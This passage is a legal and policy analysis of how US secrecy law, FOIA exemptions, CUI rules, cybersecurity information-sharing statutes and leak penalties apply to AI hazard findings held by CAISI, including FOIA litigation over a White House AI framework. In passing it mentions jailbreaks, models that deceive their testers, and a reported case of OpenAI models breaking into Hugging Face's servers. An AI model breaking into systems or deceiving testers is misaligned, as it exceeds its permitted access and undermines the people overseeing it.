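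The broadest statute on the list protects the functions and activities of the NSA. Courts have accepted it in cases against other agencies, including the National Transportation Safety Board, so it might cover a CAISI report that described the NSA's work on a model. Another statute protects information about export license applications, which would help if a developer had explained a bypass in its application. The list also includes a law on biological agents and toxins, but it mainly protects records about the laboratories that hold them and probably wouldn't cover a model's instructions for culturing a virus.

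The most useful statute for CAISI may be the one on cooperative research and development agreements, under which federal laboratories and companies do research together. The statute protects business secrets that the company brings to the project. It also lets the agency protect results of the joint work for up to five years, if they would have been confidential business information had they come from the company. CAISI could protect some test results by using these agreements. A memorandum of understanding provides this protection only if it also qualifies as such an agreement.

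### Confidential business information

A developer's own report will usually fit best under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. Courts had long required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in the leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

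To prepare for this test, a developer should limit who reads the report internally and get CAISI's written promise of confidentiality before sending it. Showing the report to a rival under a nondisclosure agreement probably wouldn't defeat the claim, but posting it online would.

The report must also be commercial. A flaw in a product the company sells is an easy case, since customers might leave if they heard about it. It would be harder to show that a purely scientific result about deception in a small research model is commercial.

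Before releasing information that might qualify, an agency must generally notify the company and consider its objections. If the agency still decides to release the report, the company can sue to block the release. But if the company publishes the report itself, there is no longer a case for keeping it secret, as with the CUI category for business information.

Exemption 4 offers much weaker protection for CAISI's own results, which the government generated. CAISI could withhold passages that would reveal what the developer told it in confidence, such as details of the model's design. It would find it harder to withhold a score showing how often the model helped with an attack.

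Requests for those results matter more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Outside scientists can't check a test they haven't seen, and customers can't find out that a model did badly. Both groups can request the results under FOIA, and CAISI would have to justify any refusal with an exemption. There is some case for withholding evaluations, because an attacker could use a published one to choose a model.

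### Internal deliberations and law enforcement

Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It protects attorney-client advice and internal debate before a decision. An email in which CAISI's staff argued about whether to warn hospitals would qualify, but the measurements they discussed usually would not. Messages between CAISI and a developer might not qualify, because the developer is outside the government and has its own interests in the outcome.

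Presidential communications are also covered, and that privilege can apply to final documents as well as drafts. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge rejected the privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government.

Exemption 7 comes closest to protecting information because it would be dangerous to disclose. One part covers records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2014, a federal appeals court applied it to maps of areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed. However, an agency must have compiled the record for law enforcement purposes, which courts have read to include some security work. An FBI file on criminals who used a model to attack a hospital would qualify, but CAISI's routine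 test of the same model probably would not, unless investigators later collected it as evidence.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Companies don't have to rely on these exemptions alone, because Congress has created two protections for information they volunteer. The older one is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, based on the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. It covers information that is not customarily public and concerns the security of critical infrastructure. The information is eligible if the company submits it voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security with a statement asking for protection.

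The department can't release a qualifying submission under FOIA, and state and local governments that receive it can't release it under their own public records laws. No one, including the government, may use a good-faith submission directly in a civil lawsuit unless the company consents in writing. So a water company could report that an AI model had found a way to hack its pumps without giving evidence to customers who might later sue.

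The protection doesn't cover facts that someone obtains independently. A regulator that found the same weakness during its own inspection could still act on it.

The program is a poor fit for most AI hazard findings. A developer that sends its report only to CAISI has not submitted it to the Department of Homeland Security, and a jailbreak or an example of deceptive behavior may have nothing to do with any particular infrastructure. The department may issue warnings based on a submission, but it must protect the company's identity and business secrets, so the program works better for collecting details than for passing them on to the engineers who need them.

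### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The second protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, and "defensive measures" against them. A company may share these with the government or other companies after removing personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

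Agencies have no discretion to release what companies share with them under the Act. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. Companies are immune from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act. When a company shares with the government, this immunity generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so a developer that emailed a report of a flaw directly to CAISI might not have it. The Act also exempts such sharing between companies from antitrust law, which would reassure two AI developers that wanted to compare attacks on their models.

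A flaw that a model has found in hospital software fits the Act very well. So does a prompt that makes a model leak a company's files, because it defeats a control that protects an information system. It is doubtful whether the Act applies to a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, for the same reason that such a prompt fits badly in the CUI category for vulnerabilities. The Act wouldn't normally cover a biological finding.

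The Act is also temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Congress has since extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. On 8 August 2026 the Senate passed a funding bill that would extend the Act to 11 December. The House had passed its own bill without an extension, but when Protect Democracy filed the memorandum on 1 September, the House was expected to accept the Senate's version within days.

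If Congress enacted that version, the Act expires on 11 December 2026. If it passed no extension, the Act expired at the end of September. The government cited the Act on 30 October as a reason to withhold records, but that doesn't show that the Act was still in force, because even after expiring it protects information that companies shared earlier.

The House put a longer, ten-year renewal in its annual defense bill. As of 1 September, the Senate's bill had no matching provision, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, had said he would not let a renewal advance without unrelated policy changes.

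### GOLD EAGLE

These dates matter for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 required for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the announcement described a system that had already begun collecting and prioritizing vulnerabilities from across industries. The White House did not name the participating companies, publish their terms or identify the clearinghouse's legal authority.

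A senior official acknowledged at the launch that without renewal of the 2015 Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Agencies could still run the clearinghouse, because the Act protects those who share information and isn't the source of the government's authority to receive it. But a developer that reported a flaw during a lapse would have no guaranteed exemption from FOIA and no immunity from a lawsuit over the report. Its lawyers might tell it to wait, which would leave the hospitals that run the software exposed to the flaw.

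CUI can't fill that gap. GOLD EAGLE could mark every incoming report as CUI and limit who reads it, but the marking would not stop a customer from suing the company or justify refusing a FOIA request. The company would have to rely on Exemption 4 or, if the flaw threatened critical infrastructure, on the older program.

### The Protect Democracy case

The White House's framework for reviewing AI models has become the main test of how much unclassified AI information the government can withhold. On 3 August 2026 an official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. According to the complaint, an official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

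The next day, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. Some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources, that the framework excludes open models and covers closed ones with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models were covered or who the government's "trusted partners" were.

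On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the terms and participants of both programs, and the legal authority for them. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows 144 backlogged requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year. Delays are common across the government, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the total backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025. When a request concerns a software flaw, a delay can accidentally protect the public, because the maintainer may release a patch before the agency answers.

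Protect Democracy sued on 1 September but did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that Congress needed to understand GOLD EAGLE before voting on the 2015 Act, and that new models were passing through a secret review every few weeks. Companies outside the process could not learn why the government had excluded them, and independent testers could not tell whether it was checking for failures like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

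Others made similar arguments but accepted some secrecy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from left and right had called for the framework's release. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked for an unclassified explanation of current policy, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that clear rules would strengthen national security by encouraging companies to build and use American models.

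In mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government.

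The government refused the narrowed request in full on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter and the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
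| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. It cited the 2015 Act under Exemption 3. It said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes, and it claimed presidential, deliberative and attorney-client privileges under Exemption 5. The index included nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

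Some of these claims look stronger than others. Withholding a draft order that contains legal discussion is a standard use of Exemption 5. Customer lists are typical confidential business information, so Exemption 4 may well protect the names of the trusted partners if the companies kept those lists private.

The claims about the framework are harder to accept. An official had called it unclassified in August, and Bot Mutiny's account doesn't explain the later use of Exemption 1. Officials might have classified the framework after the request, or parts of it might reveal the classified thresholds. But the White House had already discussed it with companies, and classifying it afterwards would make it harder for uncleared staff to follow. The use of Exemption 1 for the 28 messages is just as hard to accept. If they were classified when the government sent them, they should have gone only to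 cleared people over approved channels.

The 2015 Act also seems a strange basis for withholding a policy document. It protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone shared with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself. Presidential privilege is a more plausible argument, though the discussions with companies weaken it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims when it published its account on 6 November.

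## Penalties for mishandling or leaking CUI

Even if an agency can lawfully refuse a FOIA request for the finding, anyone who already has a copy can leak it. The CUI rule creates no crime, fine or right to sue over such a leak. The government's options against a leaker depend on whom the leaker works for, what they have signed and which other laws cover the information.

### Misuse under the CUI rule

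The Code of Federal Regulations defines misuse as any use of CUI that doesn't follow the program's policies or the laws that govern the information. This includes accidentally emailing a finding to the wrong address as well as deliberately publishing it. "Unauthorized disclosure" is narrower because only an authorized holder can commit it. Someone without authorized access who stole a finding and posted it online would break other laws, but would not have made an unauthorized disclosure under this definition.

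Section 2002.54 of *CUI Program Management*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each agency's senior CUI official to set up a process for reporting and investigating misuse. ISOO reports any findings about an incident to the offending agency for action, but the rule gives ISOO no power to punish anyone itself.

Under section 2002.56, an agency's CUI policy should reflect the agency head's existing power to take administrative action against staff who misuse CUI. If a law, regulation or government-wide policy governing a CUI category sets its own sanctions, agencies must follow them. The National Archives repeated both points in its September 2026 guidance and told agencies to explain the penalties for misuse in every contract that requires access to CUI.

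The penalty therefore comes from the law that covers the information, and the CUI marking does not increase it. The two statutes behind the category for information systems vulnerabilities set no penalty for a person who leaks. The category for proprietary business information rests partly on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute. Export control law and several other regimes for unclassified information have their own penalties.

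Because mislabeling also counts as misuse, an agency could in principle discipline an official who marked a finding as CUI to hide an embarrassing test result. An authorized holder who suspects this can challenge the marking, anonymously if they prefer, and the agency's process must protect them from retribution. If they disagree with the agency's answer, they can take the dispute to ISOO. Until the dispute is resolved, they should keep treating the finding as CUI.

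### Criminal law on classified and national defense information

Leaking classified information is not automatically a crime either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), no single statute criminalizes every such leak. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects "information relating to the national defense". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) notes that Congress has never defined "classified information", and that a classified document doesn't necessarily contain national defense information.

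The Act doesn't define national defense information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court called national defense a "generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the military and related preparations. The government must show that disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign government, and a jury decides whether the information qualifies. The information doesn't need a classification marking. A CUI report on a flaw in a missile's control software could therefore qualify, but one on a flaw in a clinic's billing program almost certainly would not.

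Under section 793, a person who willfully gives national defense information to someone not entitled to it faces up to 10 years in prison, whether or not the person held it lawfully. The section also punishes people who lose such information through gross negligence. Section 794 sets a maximum of life in prison, or death in some cases, for passing it to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another country.

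The Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced* describes how Asif Rahman printed classified documents at work and gave them to several people who were not entitled to see them. Some of the documents appeared on social media in October 2024, and the FBI arrested him within a month. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received a sentence of more than three years.

A prosecutor would find it harder to win an Espionage Act case over leaked CUI than over leaked classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service, one judge held that the government must prove a leaker had reason to believe the information could do damage, but that a jury can largely infer this if the leaker had access to classified information and the information was classified. A CUI marking doesn't support that inference, because agencies also put it on personnel files. The defense would also ask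 why the government hadn't classified the finding if its release could harm national security. Officials could answer that engineers without security clearances needed to read it, but a jury might not accept that.

Section 798 of the Espionage Act, which punishes the disclosure of classified information about codes, ciphers and communications intelligence, doesn't apply to CUI. If a model found a weakness in a cipher that the government uses, someone who leaked a report on it could face up to 10 years in prison under this section if the report was classified, but not if it was marked only as CUI.

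Prosecutors can also use a more flexible statute, 18 USC 641, which punishes the theft or conversion of government property and records. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. The government used this statute against Jonathan Randel of the Drug Enforcement Administration, who had leaked unclassified but restricted documents to a journalist. Courts disagree about when information counts as property. A federal appeals court accepted in 1991 that government information can be a "thing of value", but in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) another appeals court ruled that an agency's confidential plans for Medicare payment rates were not. An AI hazard finding might be easier to treat as property than a policy plan, since criminals and governments pay for working attacks on popular software.

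### Four people who leak the same finding

CAISI's write-up of the flaw in the hospital scheduling program is CUI in the vulnerability category. Suppose it includes design details that the maintainer supplied in confidence, but no national defense information, and someone posts it on a public forum before the patch is ready.

If the leaker is a CAISI tester, the agency can reprimand, suspend or dismiss them under the ordinary civil service rules. The tester may also have broken the Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code). The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and the offender must lose their job. The Act applies here only because the write-up contains the maintainer's confidential details. If the write-up described a flaw in a program whose code was already public, the Act might not apply, and discipline would be the main remaining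 penalty.

A tester who leaks CUI could also lose their security clearance, if they hold one. *Handling Protected Information*, a post on a forum for cleared workers, reproduces a guideline under which disclosing "classified or other protected information" may disqualify someone.

If the leaker works for a testing company that CAISI has hired, CAISI can't dismiss them, but it can cut off their access and ask the company to remove them from the project. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't generally cover contractors' employees, but it does cover private-sector staff assigned to an agency under a particular exchange program. An engineer assigned that way would face the Act's criminal penalty.

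The government's remedies would mainly be against the testing company. Depending on the contract, it could end the work or claim damages. It could also debar the company or the engineer, excluding them from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. But agencies are supposed to use debarment to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that promptly dismissed the leaker and tightened its controls would have a good argument against debarment.

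An engineer at an AI developer that signed an unpaid sharing agreement with CAISI would have less to fear from the government. The agreement must include a term on misuse, but that term only refers to penalties in other laws, and the laws behind the vulnerability category contain none that apply to this engineer. CAISI could stop sharing findings with the developer. It could also sue if the agreement were a binding contract, but a memorandum of understanding may not be one, and a court would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm to the government when the hospitals suffered most of it. Debarment would hurt only a developer that sells to the government. CAISI might also hesitate to punish a company that voluntarily lets it test new models.

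The developer would probably fire the engineer, and the software's maintainer might have a claim under trade secret law. Even if the engineer had signed ISOO's optional nondisclosure agreement, a court order against further disclosure would do little good once the write-up was on a public forum.

A hospital's computer manager who received the write-up without any agreement would face almost no penalty for mishandling or leaking it. Neither the CUI rule nor the Trade Secrets Act applies to the manager, and CAISI had only "strongly encouraged" the hospital to protect the write-up. The agency could leave the hospital off its list next time, and the hospital could discipline the manager under its own policies.

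If the finding is national defense information, section 793 can apply to all four people. However, the hospital manager would probably never have received the write-up if CAISI had classified it.

### False Claims Act settlements

The largest documented penalties connected with CUI are for companies with poor security. The Justice Department obtains them under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. In a cybersecurity case, the government argues that a company billed for its work while knowing it had not met its contract's security requirements.

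The defense contractor MORSECORP gave the Pentagon a false score for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. It corrected the record in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts, which is rare in such settlements.

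A company can also be liable without reporting a false score. Raytheon allegedly had no security plan for an internal system that it used on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The government's own assessors gave LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, a score of -170, according to the department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) concerned a single network that allegedly fell short of SP 800-171 for more than three years.

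Small suppliers can also face penalties. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes inadequate security for drawings of parts that Swiss Automation made for defense contractors. The case covered nine purchase orders, according to Mondaq's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*.

The two latest settlements date from November 2026. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked required security plans. Their parent company said it had fixed the problems and admitted no liability. The risk extends beyond weapons makers, as Johnson Controls settled over work on heating, ventilation and other building systems for NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice (AiSeek, *Johnson Controls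 agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations*, 2026).

| Company | Announced | Amount | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A whistleblower, who received $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | A former director of engineering, who received $1,512,000 |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | The companies reported themselves |
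| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | A former quality-control manager, who received $65,000 |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A government assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | A former employee, who received $375,823 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | A former director of cybersecurity, who received $2.35 million |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | A former employee, who received $850,000 |

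These eight settlements add up to about $36 million. All False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025 totaled more than $6.8 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). Honeywell paid roughly twice the $972,628 that the *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists as restitution.

The government doesn't have to show that anyone stole or leaked anything. In a related case about insecure gene-sequencing machines made by Illumina, it argued that the company's claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred, according to Mondaq's *Hardening Software Security*. A company that met every requirement would have made no false claim, even if a dishonest employee leaked a finding.

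The Aero Turbine case comes closest to a leak. According to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*, the company and its private equity owner, Gallant, allegedly gave files containing sensitive defense information to an unauthorized software company in Egypt in 2019. Even in this case, the legal violation was billing the Air Force while breaking the contract's security terms.

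The False Claims Act would be a poor fit for many agreements on AI hazard findings, because a developer that shares findings with CAISI under an unpaid memorandum makes no claim for payment. If the developer knowingly lied to CAISI about its network security, prosecutors could still use 18 USC 1001, the general law against false statements to federal agencies, which carries up to five years in prison. Neither law would apply if the developer secured its network badly but did not lie about it.

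### Punishments for actual leaks

Clear examples of the government punishing someone specifically for leaking CUI are hard to find. This is weak evidence of leniency, because agencies seldom publicize discipline and employers seldom explain dismissals. Still, the better-known punishments for leaking unclassified information were all based on laws and rules other than those for CUI.

Like Randel's prosecution, the dismissal of air marshal Robert MacLean predated the CUI program. The Transportation Security Administration fired him in April 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information about transport security. An official told him that the First Amendment did not protect the disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fired Air Marshal Defends Disclosure of Sensitive Security Info*. His whistleblower case, the agency's main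 example of discipline for such a leak, reached the Supreme Court, and he won in 2015.

In 2024, Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, received five years in prison for leaking tax returns. Tax information is a CUI category, but the law he broke was a tax statute. No comparable statute covers jailbreaks or evidence that a model deceives its testers.

### Whether the existing penalties deter leaks

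The threat of losing a job or a contract plausibly deters most people. The engineers who receive a finding usually have well-paid careers that depend on employers trusting them with secrets. Their companies want to keep their government customers and continue receiving early warning of new flaws. An employer can also act within days on evidence that would not support a criminal conviction, and people tend to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

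Milder penalties may also encourage people to take part. A hospital might refuse to receive details of a flaw if a careless email could send its IT manager to prison. Companies are more willing to admit mistakes when they expect lenient treatment, and the Justice Department gave Aero Turbine and Gallant credit for self-reporting. Whistleblower rewards give insiders a strong reason to report security failures, as six of the eight settlements suggest.

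But these arguments apply to people and companies with something to lose. An engineer who is about to leave the industry or is paid by a foreign intelligence service may not care about being fired. Someone who believes the public has a right to the finding may be willing to be fired for leaking it. Penalties for companies also arrive late. Raytheon settled a decade after its alleged failures began in 2015, and ILC settled eight years after its alleged failures began in 2018.

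Because breaching the CUI rule isn't in itself a crime, leakers are also harder to catch. To get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, investigators need probable cause to believe that it holds evidence of a crime. An employer can search its own systems but not an employee's home. If 40 engineers at five companies have read a short jailbreak prompt, nobody may ever find out who leaked it, and the threat of dismissal will then deter very little.

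The existing penalties are probably adequate for a software flaw that a small group of named engineers will fix within weeks. They are much less adequate for a method of making a virus more dangerous, because no penalty could undo a leak. Congress would have to create any stronger penalty. An OMB memorandum could create a CUI category for AI hazard findings, but it could not make leaking them a crime. If Congress wrote the authorizing law and included criminal penalties, section 2002.56 would require agencies to follow them.

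## How well agencies and contractors have followed the rules

Half of the 82 federal agencies that ISOO tracks had no finished CUI policy at the end of September 2024, almost eight years after the CUI rule took effect, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). A CUI policy tells an agency's staff how to mark a document, where to keep it and how to report a leak. If CAISI sends an AI hazard finding to an agency without a policy, it can't assume that the recipients will know how to handle it.

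### The missed deadlines and the 2022 review

In May 2020, ISOO gave agencies until the end of that year to issue a CUI policy, and until the end of 2021 to put physical and computer protections in place. Many missed both deadlines. ISOO blames much of the first delay on the pandemic, since agencies closed offices and changed how their staff worked, but the program was already about ten years old. In its report for fiscal year 2019, ISOO still wrote that CUI "will play an important role" in protecting and sharing sensitive information.

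A second delay began on 2 June 2022, when the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, opened a review of how the executive branch handles both classified information and CUI. A committee of agencies considered revising or replacing Executive Order 13556. Many agencies paused or slowed their work on CUI while they waited for the result, and some resisted ISOO's oversight in the meantime, according to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office* (2024). (NARA is the National Archives.)

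In September 2022, ISOO reminded agencies that existing laws still required them to protect sensitive information. The National Archives list of notices shows no new CUI guidance after that until March 2026. During those three and a half years, agencies worked under an old order that the White House might replace. ISOO's managers expected a new executive order in 2024, but the review produced no new policy.

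### What agencies have reported

ISOO asks agencies each year whether they have completed three steps. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 50% reported having a CUI policy, 51% the required physical protection and 41% secure computer systems. About 5% had not started or did not answer, and the rest were still working on the steps. The inspector general's audit had counted 40 agencies with policies slightly earlier, and that number had risen only to 41 by the end of September 2024.

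Eleven of the 15 cabinet departments had finished their policies on Controlled Unclassified Information, compared with 30 of the 67 other agencies. The National Archives, which runs the program, had not finished its own. The Interior Department did not expect to complete its physical protection until September 2031.

The picture is mixed for the agencies most likely to handle AI hazard findings. The dates in this table are the agencies' own targets.

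| Agency | CUI policy | Physical protection | Computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (includes CAISI) | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Defense (includes the NSA) | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Homeland Security | Complete | Complete | No date set |
| Energy | Complete | Complete | January 2027 |
| Treasury | Complete | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| CIA | December 2026 | Complete | December 2027 |

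Commerce, which houses CAISI, was one of only three cabinet departments to report completing all three steps, along with Defense and Justice. That helps protect a finding that stays at CAISI, but one that CAISI shares with its partners could reach a department that has not finished securing its computers for CUI.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, gave the latest date for a policy, 31 December 2029, nine years after the deadline. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that hackers broke into an unclassified system belonging to that office and the CIA in November 2026. A second source told the outlet that classified systems were not affected. The breach doesn't prove that either agency had broken the CUI rules, because intruders can also get into systems that meet the moderate standard.

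The figures have probably improved since 2024. If every agency met its own target, 76 of the 82 would have a policy by now, although most of them had already missed one deadline. The 2024 figures are one reporting cycle old, since ISOO released its report for fiscal year 2025 in the autumn of 2026, according to its *Controlled Unclassified Information Office (CUI)* news page.

A bigger problem is that agencies rate their own compliance. ISOO's 2024 figures also leave out training, self-inspection and the accuracy of markings, which would better show how staff handle documents. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, had reported that its CUI policy and physical protection were complete. But in November 2026 its inspector general reported that staff in its buildings division "lack a clear understanding" of the requirements for sensitive information, according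 to *Government’s landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information* (Will, 2026). The division had also lost staff to cuts.

### ISOO's own oversight

ISOO is supposed to catch such problems, but it has struggled to carry out its oversight duties. The National Archives' inspector general hired an accounting firm, Williams Adley, to examine ISOO's work from January 2021 through June 2023. The auditors interviewed ISOO's staff and studied its records but did not test documents at other agencies, so their report assesses ISOO's supervision and not how well agencies marked their documents.

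The CUI rule gives ISOO 12 duties. The auditors concluded in June 2024 that ISOO had not actively performed, or had not fully documented, six of them. ISOO had not convened the CUI Advisory Council, through which agencies comment on policy, since June 2022. It had not updated the Registry's change log since September 2022. It could not show that it had approved categories, reviewed agencies' policies or settled disputes in a timely way, and it had only limited records of guidance on self-inspection.

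ISOO's managers told the auditors that they were short of resources and had put oversight ahead of writing internal procedures, so the missing paperwork doesn't prove that ISOO neglected the work. The managers generally agreed with the findings and with the six recommendations, most of which were about writing those procedures down. But some of the gaps would matter to anyone relying on CUI for AI findings, because ISOO would have to approve a new category for AI and might have to settle a developer's dispute with CAISI over a marking.

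The auditors also learned that ISOO relied on institutional memory to decide which agencies to survey. It had no written procedure for identifying every agency that handles CUI, so its percentages might exclude some of them.

ISOO checks classified documents more directly. In fiscal year 2024, its inspectors visited five agencies, reviewed 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common mistake was leaving out a required list of sources, which is much less serious than classifying something that should be public. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information, so the sample doesn't represent the whole government. ISOO's report has no equivalent error rate for CUI, but its findings show that choosing classification over CUI wouldn't guarantee correct marking.

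Agencies can let far more people designate CUI than can make the original decision to classify. This makes the CUI program faster to use but its quality harder to control. Agencies reported 1,661 officials with original classification authority in 2024, and ISOO thought many of them didn't need it.

### The Defense Department audits

The Defense Department's record shows that an agency's own report of "complete" may mean little. In 2023, the department's inspector general published an audit of its CUI program, which the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested. According to ClearanceJobs, the audit found the department's procedures "haphazard, inconsistent, and ineffective". The auditors found that parts of the department had not made sure that documents and emails carried the required markings, or that staff and contractors had completed their training.

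The committee had asked for the audit because it worried that officials were using CUI to avoid transparency and oversight. According to ClearanceJobs, the inspector general indirectly confirmed the concern but blamed mistakes rather than deliberate concealment. For example, the Defense Department and the National Archives disagreed about whether people in the legislative branch count as federal government officials. An employee who thinks they don't might refuse to send a marked document to the program's oversight committee, believing in good faith that the rules forbid it.

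The inspector general returned to the subject in January 2026 with an advisory on dissemination markings (DODIG-2026-047). These markings would determine whether an engineer at an AI company may read a finding, so confusion about them can be as harmful as a missing banner.

The department may have improved between the 2023 audit and its report to ISOO the following year. Both accounts could also be accurate, because an agency can have a finished policy that its staff don't follow.

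### Contractors

A contractor can't properly protect information that the agency hasn't identified. But many contractors have fallen short even where their duties were clear. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in July 2019 that contractors were not consistently using required protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The False Claims Act settlements also suggest that contractors have failed to meet their obligations.

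Those cases can't show how common the problem is. Prosecutors learn of most of them from insiders, who have no reason to report a company that follows the rules. Because outside assessments were suspended in July 2026, the government still lacks a broad independent measure of how well defense contractors follow the rules.

ISOO has been waiting for the government-wide contract rule that would cover companies outside defense, and it calls the rule a key part of putting the program into practice. Until the rule is final, each civilian agency has to write its own contract terms or borrow someone else's, and a company with several government customers may have to reconcile different terms.

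### The September 2026 notices

ISOO tried to restart the program on 2 September 2026 with two notices. The first, on implementation, rescinded the 2020 deadlines and the 2022 notice about the White House review, so agencies can no longer cite a pending review as a reason to wait. ISOO set no new deadlines, but it told agencies that Executive Order 13556 already requires all of them to have a working program. It will rely on their annual reports to see whether they do.

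National Archives guidance restates the basic duties. Each agency must put a senior official in charge, and that official appoints a program manager who has direct access to them. Everyone who handles CUI must take initial and refresher training, and the agency must track who has completed it. Agencies must inspect their own programs at least once a year. When an agency decides a challenge to a marking, it must tell all authorized holders of the document, including those at other agencies. This notice would help an AI developer that had received a mislabeled finding and did not know anyone had disputed the label.

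The second notice (ISOO, 2026) limits agencies to three kinds of waivers, which are permissions to skip some of the rules. Two of them, one for CUI in general and one for large stores of old documents, let an agency leave CUI unmarked while it stays inside the agency, if marking it would be excessively burdensome. CAISI could use the general waiver for its own working files but would have to mark them before sending them to a developer.

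The third kind is the waiver for exigent circumstances. ISOO wants agencies to use it only in "extremely rare cases", when it is necessary to prevent harm to the agency or its staff, or to keep information moving in an emergency. Inconvenience would not be enough. ISOO's examples include a pandemic, a fire that destroys a building and "a critical need to immediately share information". If a model found a flaw that criminals were already using against hospitals, CAISI would have a good case under the last example.

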